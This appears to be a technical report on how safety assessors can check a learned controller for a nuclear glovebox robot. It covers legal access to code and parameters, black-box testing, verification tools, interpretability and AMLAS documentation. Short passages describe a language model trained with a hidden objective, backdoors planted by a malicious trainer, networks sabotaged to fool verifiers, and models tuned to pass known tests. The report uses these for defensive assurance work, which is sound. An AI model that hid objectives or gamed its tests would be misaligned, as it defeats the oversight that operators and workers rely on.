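EU law gives some authorities a right to see inside a product. The access provisions in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, mainly concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission with the amendments of July 2026, covers market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on the market. *Annex VII*, also published by the Commission, covers notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain products before sale. A separate law, Regulation 2023/1230, covers machines and is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

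| Provision | Who can ask, and for what | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74(13) | A market surveillance authority, for source code | The authority gives reasons; it needs the code to assess conformity with Chapter III, Section 2, the requirements for high-risk systems; and tests, audits and checks based on the supplier's data and documents are exhausted or have proved insufficient |
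| AI Act, Annex VII, point 4.5 | A notified body, for "the training and trained models", including the relevant parameters | The body gives reasons; it needs access to assess conformity with the same requirements; all other reasonable means are exhausted and have proved insufficient; and EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 10(3) | A competent national authority, for the source code or programming logic in the technical documentation | The authority gives reasons, and needs the material to check compliance with the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation |

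Data are easier to get than code under the AI Act. Both kinds of body have a right to full access to the training, validation and testing data where they need it for their tasks, without having to try other means first. A notified body that is not satisfied with the supplier's tests must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. Giving access to data before code is reasonable for a learned model, since the data often reveal more about its likely weaknesses. Leaving the parameters until last is less reasonable, because some checks in the third row of the table of access levels have no substitute.

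The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the dates from which the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Until the requirements apply, a request for source code under Article 74(13) has little purpose, because the request has to be for checking compliance with them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

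The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. This takes AI in machinery out of the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to van der Zwaan's *From freeze to flow*.

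This move may weaken access to learned models in robots. The Commission's additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. Those provisions do not include Article 74 or Annex VII. The Machinery Regulation's provision on access covers "source code or programming logic", and it is doubtful that a list of trained weights is either. An authority could argue that it needs the parameters under Article 10(10), which requires manufacturers to provide all the information necessary to demonstrate conformity. The technical documentation for autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data must describe the data and the development and testing processes where appropriate, but a description provides much less information than the data themselves.

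An authority can ask for a machine's source code without first exhausting other methods, which the AI Act would require. Manufacturers must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after they place the machine on the market.

These rights belong to authorities and notified bodies, so plant operators and their consultants cannot use them. They also give ONR no power over a supplier to a British plant. ONR's influence comes through the operator's site licence, which, as Parkes notes, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. If the supplier's secrecy makes an adequate case impossible, the operator has to choose another product or give the model a less important role.

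### Limits in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict when governments can demand source code. Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a person of another member country, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court can still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. This exception would probably cover an inquiry into one glovebox, but not a rule that every foreign supplier must file its source code before sale.

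The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that the UK joined in December 2024, has a similar ban in Article 14.17. The ban covers only mass-market software and products containing it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure, so it would probably not apply to a controller built specially for a nuclear plant. The article also leaves companies free to negotiate access in their contracts.

Article 207 of the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement is broader because its ban is not limited to conditions on import or sale. It makes exceptions for courts and competition authorities, among others, but its public safety exception concerns users online, so it is unlikely to cover someone working beside a robot. An EU authority that wanted the source code of a British machine would probably have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which include measures necessary to protect human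 life or health.

All three clauses restrict governments rather than buyers, so they do not stop an operator from making access a condition of purchase. They were also written with conventional software in mind. On a plain reading, trained parameters are neither source code nor an algorithm, since an algorithm is a sequence of steps. An authority might therefore face fewer obstacles under these agreements if it requests the parameters rather than the program that reads them.

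### Whether testing from outside can be enough

The legal and contractual difficulties would matter much less if black-box testing could provide all the necessary evidence. Google took roughly this position in 2021, when it told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

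They argue that black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which ones the testers choose. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw. When a test fails, the tester learns little about the cause.

Their most concrete point concerns the search for failures. An auditor with the parameters can calculate the gradient of the output, which shows how a small change in each pixel would change the force. Suppose that the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and that each pixel raises or lowers the force by 0.01 newtons per unit of brightness. If a tester changes every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the force typically changes by about

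0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01 newtons.

An auditor with the gradient can choose the direction for each pixel so that all the effects add up:

0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1 newton.

The disturbance is no larger, but it has 100 times the effect. A tester without the parameters can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 10,001 runs. At 10 milliseconds per run, each estimate takes about 100 seconds, and a search with 1,000 such steps would take 28 hours. That is feasible if the tester can feed in digital images, but a tester who can only place objects in front of the product's camera can't change one pixel at a time.

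*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper does not settle when auditors need more. Much of what Casper and colleagues argue is compatible with this position, but not with the view that black-box access is enough for a safety-critical product.

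TÜV SÜD, a certification company, and QuantPi, which tests AI systems, came close to that position in October 2026. According to their press release, *TÜV SÜD and QuantPi are joining forces to ensure AI safety* (lifePR), QuantPi's platform can describe a system's behaviour with statistical guarantees without needing the model's parameters or training data. The companies intend to use the results as evidence for certification, at first mainly for robots and other industrial uses.

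This claim comes from two companies with services to sell. The release contains no test results or independent evaluation of the method. It describes QuantPi's quality management system as "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, which does not mean it is accredited to that standard. QuantPi's chief executive also mentions formal recognition by a notified body, but that body is probably TÜV SÜD, his company's partner. An assessor who receives such evidence should ask for an evaluation by people with no stake in the product. Ideally, they would plant known faults in several models and count how many the method finds.

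The statistical idea behind the claim is sound. If testers draw inputs at random in the proportions that occur in real use, they can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing how the model works internally, although the number of tests needed grows quickly as the tolerable rate falls. Access to the model's parameters would not make that calculation more valid. Its weak point is the choice of inputs, and the press release acknowledges that the environments of such robots are difficult to model and test in full.

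Casper and colleagues' argument also has limits for a glovebox. Their paper is a review, not an experiment comparing audits at different levels of access, and much of its evidence concerns deliberate attempts to make language models or image classifiers fail. Nobody inside a sealed glovebox is altering images to mislead the controller. But worn tools, reflections and dirt on the lens may produce rare images that no tester thought to include, and an auditor with access to the parameters is more likely to find the weaknesses those images would expose.

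ONR's practice for smart devices suggests a sensible compromise. Black-box evidence may be enough where the claim on the model is modest and a separate guard provides most of the protection. If the safety case depends on the model itself, the operator should insist on access to the parameters and inference code, and preferably the training data.

### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle software

Experts may disagree about code even when they have access to it. After many drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated unexpectedly, two teams examined the throttle-control software, which was all conventional code.

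In a 2011 review for the US road-safety regulator, NASA engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code with several tools and also tested vehicles. They found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed incidents, but said this did not prove that such a failure was impossible.

Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, led the other review, on behalf of people suing Toyota. His team studied the code for about 18 months in a secure room. In October 2013 he testified in an Oklahoma case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007, killing the passenger and injuring the driver. He said that the processor ran programs called tasks in turn, and that one corrupted bit in memory could stop the task that calculated the throttle opening. That task also contained several of the protective functions, so its failure could leave the throttle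 open and disable some of the protection at the same time. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages.

The teams had not seen all the same material. Barr's team had code that NASA had not reviewed, for a second processor that monitored the main one. NASA had also understood that the main processor's memory could correct corrupted bits, but Barr testified that in the 2005 Camry it could not. NASA checked a selection of the MISRA C coding rules and found about 7,000 violations, while Barr's team reported about 80,000 against the 2004 edition.

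NASA and Barr were also answering different questions. NASA was looking for a fault that would explain the incidents drivers had reported. Barr was asked whether the software was defective and whether it could have caused a crash, in a civil case where the plaintiffs had to show only that their account was more likely than not to be true. His team demonstrated the failure by deliberately stopping the task in a test car, which showed that the failure was possible but not that it had happened on the road in 2007. A corrupted bit would have left no trace. The verdict therefore does not show that NASA was wrong.

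Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods. The Toyota reviews show how much this matters. An assessor given a favourable code review should find out which files the reviewers read, which of the supplier's statements they took on trust, and what question they were trying to answer. Disagreements about a learned model may be even harder to settle, because a reviewer can seldom identify one part of a large network for engineers to stop, as Barr could with the task he blamed.

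## Examining the trained parameters

Suppose the supplier of the glovebox controller hands over everything, including the parameters θ and the code that reads them. The assessor opens the parameter file and finds a million numbers, most of them between −1 and 1. A short script can check for gross errors, such as a "not a number" value or a file that differs from the approved version. It is much harder to find out whether a controller with these parameters will keep the arm off the wall.

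### Why no weight has a requirement of its own

The network that calculates the distance between two arms on a rail has only six parameters, but even there no single one carries a requirement:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

One requirement is that y must be zero when the arms are at the same position. The network meets it because the two weights in each row of W add up to zero. The requirement therefore depends on four weights together, so a reviewer could not tell whether one weight was right by looking at it alone.

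The weights can also change without affecting behaviour. If training had doubled the first row of W to (2, −2) and halved v[1] to 0.5, every output would be the same. Training could also have produced the two neurons in the opposite order. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orders, and the network can give the same outputs with any of them. Asking whether 0.37 is the right value for a particular weight therefore makes no sense, and assessors need methods that deal with many parameters at once.

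### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage. A tester chooses a threshold t, runs the tests, and counts the neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one of them:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

The tester first scales the outputs in each layer to lie between 0 and 1. In the two-arm network with t = 0.5, the input (1, 0) activates only the first hidden neuron, so coverage of the hidden neurons is 50%. Adding the input (0, 1) raises coverage to 100%. This second test also exposes the wrong sign in v[2], which the single test with full code coverage missed. *DeepXplore* similarly found neuron coverage much more informative than code coverage. In three networks, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons.

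Tests that achieve complete neuron coverage can still miss a dangerous fault. Suppose v is correct, but training has set the second weight in the first row of W to −0.5 instead of −1.

| Input | True distance | Output of the faulty network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two tests pass and activate both hidden neurons. But when both arms are at position 1, and therefore touching, the network gives a distance of 0.5. The fault is in how strongly a neuron responds to one of its inputs, and neuron coverage records only whether the neuron was active.

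The main evidence against using neuron coverage as a target comes from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They started with two standard algorithms that look for small image changes that make a network fail, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. Using eight networks that classified digits or photographs, or steered a car, they generated 2,095 test sets containing more than 200,000 images.

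They then examined 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the number of failures found. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations negative. For the glovebox, this would mean spending test effort on images the camera will never take.

The experiment may understate the value of neuron coverage. The search had to pursue two goals, so it is not surprising that it sometimes did worse at finding failures. The "defects" were also tiny, deliberate changes to images, whereas a glovebox assessor worries more about reflections and hidden walls. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that the measure is useless.

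Other work supports this. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from the search for failures rather than from the high coverage that accompanied it. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained models on tests generated by a coverage-driven tool. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), model quality did not rise with coverage, and the tool was less effective than a search that simply followed the gradient.

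Researchers have proposed many refinements, but these have problems too. One prominent successor, NLC, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary across the tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that its value can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger set checks everything the smaller one did. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10% from order alone. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop.

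Some other criteria require too much computation. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) lists one whose computation grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons.

Neuron coverage is probably still useful as a warning. If a whole group of neurons stays inactive throughout the supplier's tests, the assessor should ask which situations would activate it. But high coverage deserves little weight in a safety case. Coverage also depends on the threshold the tester chooses. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduces the same input's coverage of the same network from 67% to 17%.

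### Proving a property for a whole region of inputs

Formal verification can establish something that no number of individual tests can, because it covers every input in a region at once. The engineer specifies a region D of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and a tool tries to prove that

f(x; θ) is in S for every x in D.

The simplest method replaces each number in the calculation with an interval. Suppose that the first arm is somewhere in [0.6, 1] and the second somewhere in [0, 0.4]. Then:

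x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.2, 1], so h₁ lies in [0.2, 1]

x₂ − x₁ lies in [−1, −0.2], so h₂ = 0

y = h₁ + h₂ lies in [0.2, 1]

This proves that the network gives a distance of at least 0.2 at every one of the infinitely many positions in the region. The calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once.

If both arms can be anywhere in [0, 1], the same method gives a looser bound. Both differences lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1], and the method bounds y by [0, 2], although the true maximum is 1. It overestimates because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, when in fact they can never both be positive. In a network with many layers, such overestimates can build up until the bounds are useless.

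Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define soundness and completeness for verification tools. A tool is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since they cannot prove the true property that y is at most 1.

A complete solver closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. Here it needs only two:

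if x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1

if x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1

Each case fixes whether a neuron is active, which makes the function linear and easy to bound. However, each neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. An alternative is to split the inputs into boxes. Halving the range of each arm gives four boxes and also proves that y is at most 1. But halving the range of every pixel in a 10,000-pixel camera image would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

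Modern tools avoid most of the splitting by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain intervals. For any s between −1 and 1, max(0, s) is at most (s + 1)/2. With s = x₁ − x₂, this gives

y ≤ (s + 1)/2 + (−s + 1)/2 = 1.

The two s terms cancel, so the method proves the exact maximum without splitting the problem into cases. In larger networks the formulas usually leave some gap between the proven bound and the true maximum, and the tool splits only where it has to. The problem remains NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

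When a property is false, a complete solver finds a counterexample, a specific input that violates it, without the engineer having to guess which input to try. Suppose the engineer asks for a proof that y is never negative for arms anywhere in [0, 1]. For the correct network, the interval [0, 2] proves this. For the network with v[2] = −1, the interval is [−1, 1], which leaves open whether y can be negative. The solver then examines the case x₁ < x₂, where y = x₁ − x₂, and finds the value −1 at the input (0, 1).

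### ACAS Xu, then and now

The best-known example of this kind of proof concerns ACAS Xu, a system for preventing collisions between aircraft. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise an aircraft when and how to turn. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each takes five inputs that describe the situation, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories.

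Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. One requires, roughly, that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A lower score is better. They could write such properties because each input has a physical meaning. The first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

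The same 186 cases are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of just under two minutes per case. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since most tools now use graphics processors, but much of it comes from better methods.

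### The 2026 verification competition

The competition is also the best guide to what verification can do for larger networks. Thirteen tools took part, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
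| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising objects indoors as the camera moves | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs with mostly two-valued weights | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

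Size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the cases unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use operations that are harder to bound. Difficulty also depends on the range of inputs a property covers, and some of the VGG-16 properties allowed only a single pixel to change.

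The indoor benchmark is the closest to a glovebox, but its typical cases allow the camera to move by only 0.01 mm or turn by only 0.00025 degrees. Covering 1 cm of movement in each of three directions with regions 0.02 mm wide would take 500³ = 125 million proofs, for one arrangement of tools under one lamp. These proofs show that the model tolerates vibration, but they don't show that it recognises the wall.

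Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, though this usually makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way. The two most accurate classified about 84% and 85% of small test photographs correctly, but the verification tool could prove the answer correct for every change of up to 0.8% of full brightness on only 66% and 60% of the photographs. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 cases remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, a total of about 35 days of computing.

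### Mistakes by the verification tools

A verification tool is also software, and a false proof from it would hide a fault in the model, so it would be at least a class T2 tool under IEC 61508. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94.

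The real number of false proofs could be higher, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They detect a false proof when another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 cases, while the winner proved 123. The people who built that benchmark had already removed most cases with counterexamples, so it would probably not expose a faulty tool. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so an assessor should not rely on its perfect score.

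Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, was developed in two months with an AI coding assistant. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, which is good behavioural evidence, but it would have little of the process evidence that assessors expect of a safety tool. The best solution is for tools to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Until then, an assessor can run two tools from different teams on the same property.

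### Writing the property down

A proof covers only the stated property in the stated region. For example, in the two-arm network with the wrong sign in v[2], the second hidden neuron is always inactive when the first arm is in [0.6, 1] and the second is in [0, 0.4]. The faulty network therefore has the same proven bounds in that region as the correct one, and an assessor who received only that proof would have no reason to suspect the fault.

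Engineers can list the input regions that matter when the inputs are positions, speeds and masses, as in the 41-parameter network for clear space. One competition benchmark covers the whole input range of small control systems with two to six inputs, and the competition's winner settled all 12 of the benchmark's cases.

Images are much harder, because nobody can write limits on pixel values that pick out the images showing a wall partly hidden by a tool. Most proofs about image networks start from one test image and show that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly. This is useful evidence about how the network handles camera noise. But it doesn't show that the answer for the original image was right, and it doesn't cover images that differ more, such as one with an unfamiliar tool.

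One way around this is to attach an image generator to the front of the network. One benchmark models an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A generator turns these four numbers into an image, which the controller uses to produce a steering command. Engineers can then state properties in terms of position and heading, and nine tools settled all 60 cases. However, the proof depends on the generator, which is another learned model. If the generator never produces an image with glare on the lens, the proof does not cover that condition.

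### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Most verification tools analyze the exact mathematical function f, but the plant runs a program that rounds. Szász and colleagues proved that a tool can be sound for f but unsound for the program, because rounding depends on the order of additions. Many systems set that order automatically, according to the hardware, the software library and the number of images they process together.

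Szász and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on details of the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy switched between the same two figures when the same processor handled ten images at a time instead of one. They then ran eight well-known verification tools on the altered networks, some in several configurations. Every tool failed to detect at least two of the four alterations.

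These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything similar. In the two-arm network, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes y by less than a millionth, so a proven minimum of 0.2 still holds for any practical purpose. The helicopter weight estimator described earlier also showed very small differences, although its developers checked only a sample of them. The risk is greater when the assessor has reason to distrust whoever trained the model, or when a proof leaves almost no margin.

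Szász and colleagues offer no finished solution, but they suggest a possible one. If the program always performs the operations in the same known order, a tool can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, so its bounds hold for the program itself. A fixed, known order is another advantage of generated C code that runs on a single core without an operating system, provided the compiler does not rearrange the arithmetic. A supplier who runs the model on a graphics processor with a closed library may be unable to state the order of operations. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses whole numbers with an agreed scale, also allows strict limits on rounding.

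### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms how a model reaches its outputs. For an image network, the simplest tool is a heat map that shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. If the map for the glovebox model showed that the force depended mainly on a reflection from the lamp, the designers would have found a serious fault that ordinary tests might miss.

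A reassuring explanation is much weaker evidence. At the input (1, 0), the correct two-arm network has the gradient (1, −1), so y rises as the first arm moves up the rail and falls as the second arm moves up, as an engineer would hope. The network with the wrong sign in v[2] has the same gradient at that input, because its second hidden neuron is inactive there. The explanation is accurate for both networks, but the faulty one gives a distance of −1 at (0, 1).

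Much of the research in 2025 concerned language models, which are far larger than any model suitable for a glovebox. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps behind individual answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A Google DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders, a popular method that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. These features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler classifier trained directly on the internal activity.

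*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, reports the experiment most relevant to an assessor. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This supports the case for access, but the experiment involved only one model and four teams. The successful teams also knew there was something to find and could search the training data as well as the parameters.

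Interpretability is most useful for identifying possible faults, which the assessor can then check with a test or a proof. It cannot yet support a claim that a model has no dangerous faults, because nobody knows what proportion of faults the methods miss. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a published pattern for presenting interpretability in a safety argument, but even a well-organised argument needs that proportion. Researchers could estimate it by planting faults in models and counting how many the methods miss.

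Even that estimate would not account for deliberate sabotage. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model a malicious trainer can plant behaviour that no feasible inspection of the parameters would reveal. An operator concerned about this threat has to control who trains the model and what data and software they use.

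## Documenting requirements, data and training in place of a design

To control who trains the model and on what data, an operator needs records of both. The assessor needs the same records because a learned model has no design document. The nearest substitutes for one are a statement of what the model must do, a description of its data and a log of its training.

In the usual V-shaped diagram of development, each stage of specification and design on the left has matching tests on the right. Adelard uses this diagram to show that testers of an AI component have no design to check its parameters against, because the left side ends with a general requirement and a set of training data.

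### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, fills part of this gap. It divides assurance work into six stages that run alongside development (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). Each stage ends with a written argument based on a template, and together the arguments form the safety case for the learned component.

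| Stage | Main documents | What the argument claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component meets these requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the model; results of validating them | The model's requirements express the allocated ones correctly, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; data generation log; validation results | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
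| 4. Learning | The model; development log; internal test results | The developers built the model in a suitable way, and it passes their own tests |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement in checks independent of its developers |
| 6. Deployment | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results | The component meets its safety requirements inside the real system, and will go on doing so |

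In the first stage, engineers state what the component must do without mentioning any particular technology. If a guard also stops the glovebox arm, they can set less demanding requirements for the model. The template assumes that this allocation is correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption. An allocation mistake like the one in the 737 MAX would therefore go undetected through all six stages.

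Developers can test the requirements from the second stage before they have a model. They simulate a component that meets the requirements, preferably one that barely meets them, and check whether the system stays safe.

Developers train and tune the model on the development data and try it on the internal test data. A separate team then tests it on the verification data, which that team collects with the aim of making the model fail. The developers must not see the verification data, because they could train the model to handle those cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

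The log of erroneous behaviour lists the mistakes the model is likely to make, so that the designers of the surrounding system can prepare for them. For instance, if the network stops detecting a tool for a few images, conventional code can treat the tool as still present.

### A requirement that testers can check

"Avoid collisions" is too vague to test. Suppose that the glovebox designers divide the task, so that a network estimates the distance from the tool to the nearest wall and conventional code calculates the resisting force from it. The requirement on the network then follows from how the arm moves. With invented figures:

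- the arm moves at up to 200 mm per second;
- the controls take 0.1 seconds to build up full resistance, and the arm covers 20 mm in that time;
- the arm then needs another 15 mm to stop;
- resistance begins when the estimated distance falls to 60 mm.

Resistance must therefore begin while the tool is at least 35 mm from the wall. If the network overestimates the distance by no more than 20 mm, its estimate will have fallen to 60 mm by the time the true distance is 40 mm. This leaves a margin of 5 mm. A new image arrives every 10 milliseconds, and the arm moves 2 mm between images. Waiting for the next image can use up 2 mm of the margin and one bad estimate another 2 mm, but a second bad estimate would use up too much. The designers can now write:

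*At true distances up to 100 mm, the estimate must not exceed the true distance by more than 20 mm on two images in a row.*

This is a performance requirement. AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements, which state the variations under which the performance must hold. For the glovebox, these variations might be every approved tool, a stated range of light levels, and up to half of the wall hidden from the camera. They should also include faults elsewhere in the system, such as a flickering lamp. Adelard expects surprising behaviour mainly on inputs that the data represent poorly, and a failing component can produce such inputs.

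The requirements also need a limit on underestimates, because controls that often resist in open space would make the work difficult and tempt operators to switch the function off. They need a tolerable failure rate as well, because no finite number of tests can show that two bad estimates never occur together.

### Requirements on the data

AMLAS groups data requirements under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It has a separate rule that the data sets must be independent of each other, but this fits in the same table.

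| Property | Possible requirement for the glovebox | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image comes from the approved type of camera in its approved position | Compare the camera details stored with the images |
| Completeness | The images cover every combination of tool, light level and hidden wall | Count the images for each combination |
| Accuracy | The distance recorded for each image is within 2 mm of the true one | Measure a random sample again |
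| Balance | At least 30% of the images show the tool within 100 mm of the wall | Count them |
| Independence | No recording session supplies images to more than one data set | Compare the session numbers |

The accuracy of the recorded distances limits what a test can show. If the distances may be wrong by 2 mm, a measured overestimate of 19 mm could really be 21 mm, so the tester has to apply a limit of 18 mm instead of 20. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors with better labels. Three eye specialists first labelled the images by majority vote, then produced the better labels by discussing the images until they agreed.

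Balance in the training data matters because ordinary operation produces few dangerous cases. If the tool is near the wall 1% of the time, 10,000 ordinary images include only about 100 that show it there. The data can also underrepresent some of the people the model will be used for. In the training data for a DeepMind model that predicted kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men, although doctors would use the model for women too.

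Developers can easily break the independence rule without noticing. Suppose they randomly assign 80% of the frames in a video to training. The frames just before and just after a test frame each have an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Most test frames would have a near copy in the training data, and the model could pass the test by memorizing those copies.

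Using one test set to choose among models also makes the chosen model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a supplier trains 20 models that each have a true failure rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. The models will fail on 10 images on average, but if their errors are independent, the best will typically fail on only 4 or 5. Its reported failure rate would then be about half the true rate, purely by luck. The log should therefore record how many models the developers tried, and the final test should use images that played no part in the choice.

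### Counting the conditions

To check completeness, developers divide each condition into categories and multiply. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of partial covering:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cells.

The developers then count the images in each cell and report the empty cells. An empty cell might represent a 40 mph sign, half covered, in light rain in the early morning. A set of 10,000 images, however carefully chosen, would leave at least 6,856 cells empty. Filling every cell is impossible for most practical systems, so the developers have to explain why each gap is acceptable or collect more data.

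The count depends on the categories. If the developers replaced the seven kinds of weather with "dry" and "wet", there would be only 4,816 cells, and many of the gaps would disappear without any new images. An assessor should ask why the developers chose their categories before looking at the percentage of cells filled. A filled cell may also contain only images from one afternoon.

### The data life cycles for cars and aircraft

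ISO/PAS 8800, the AI safety document for road vehicles, defines a separate life cycle for data, which runs from safety analysis through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. The steps from requirements to validation are close to the third stage of AMLAS. The main additions are the analysis of how faults in the data could lead to harm and the maintenance of the data.

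Maintenance is important because car developers keep adding data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuous loop in which developers collect a model's mistakes from the road, label them, retrain the model and install it again. Each pass creates a new data set and a new model, so developers need to repeat the checks on the data as well as the tests on the model.

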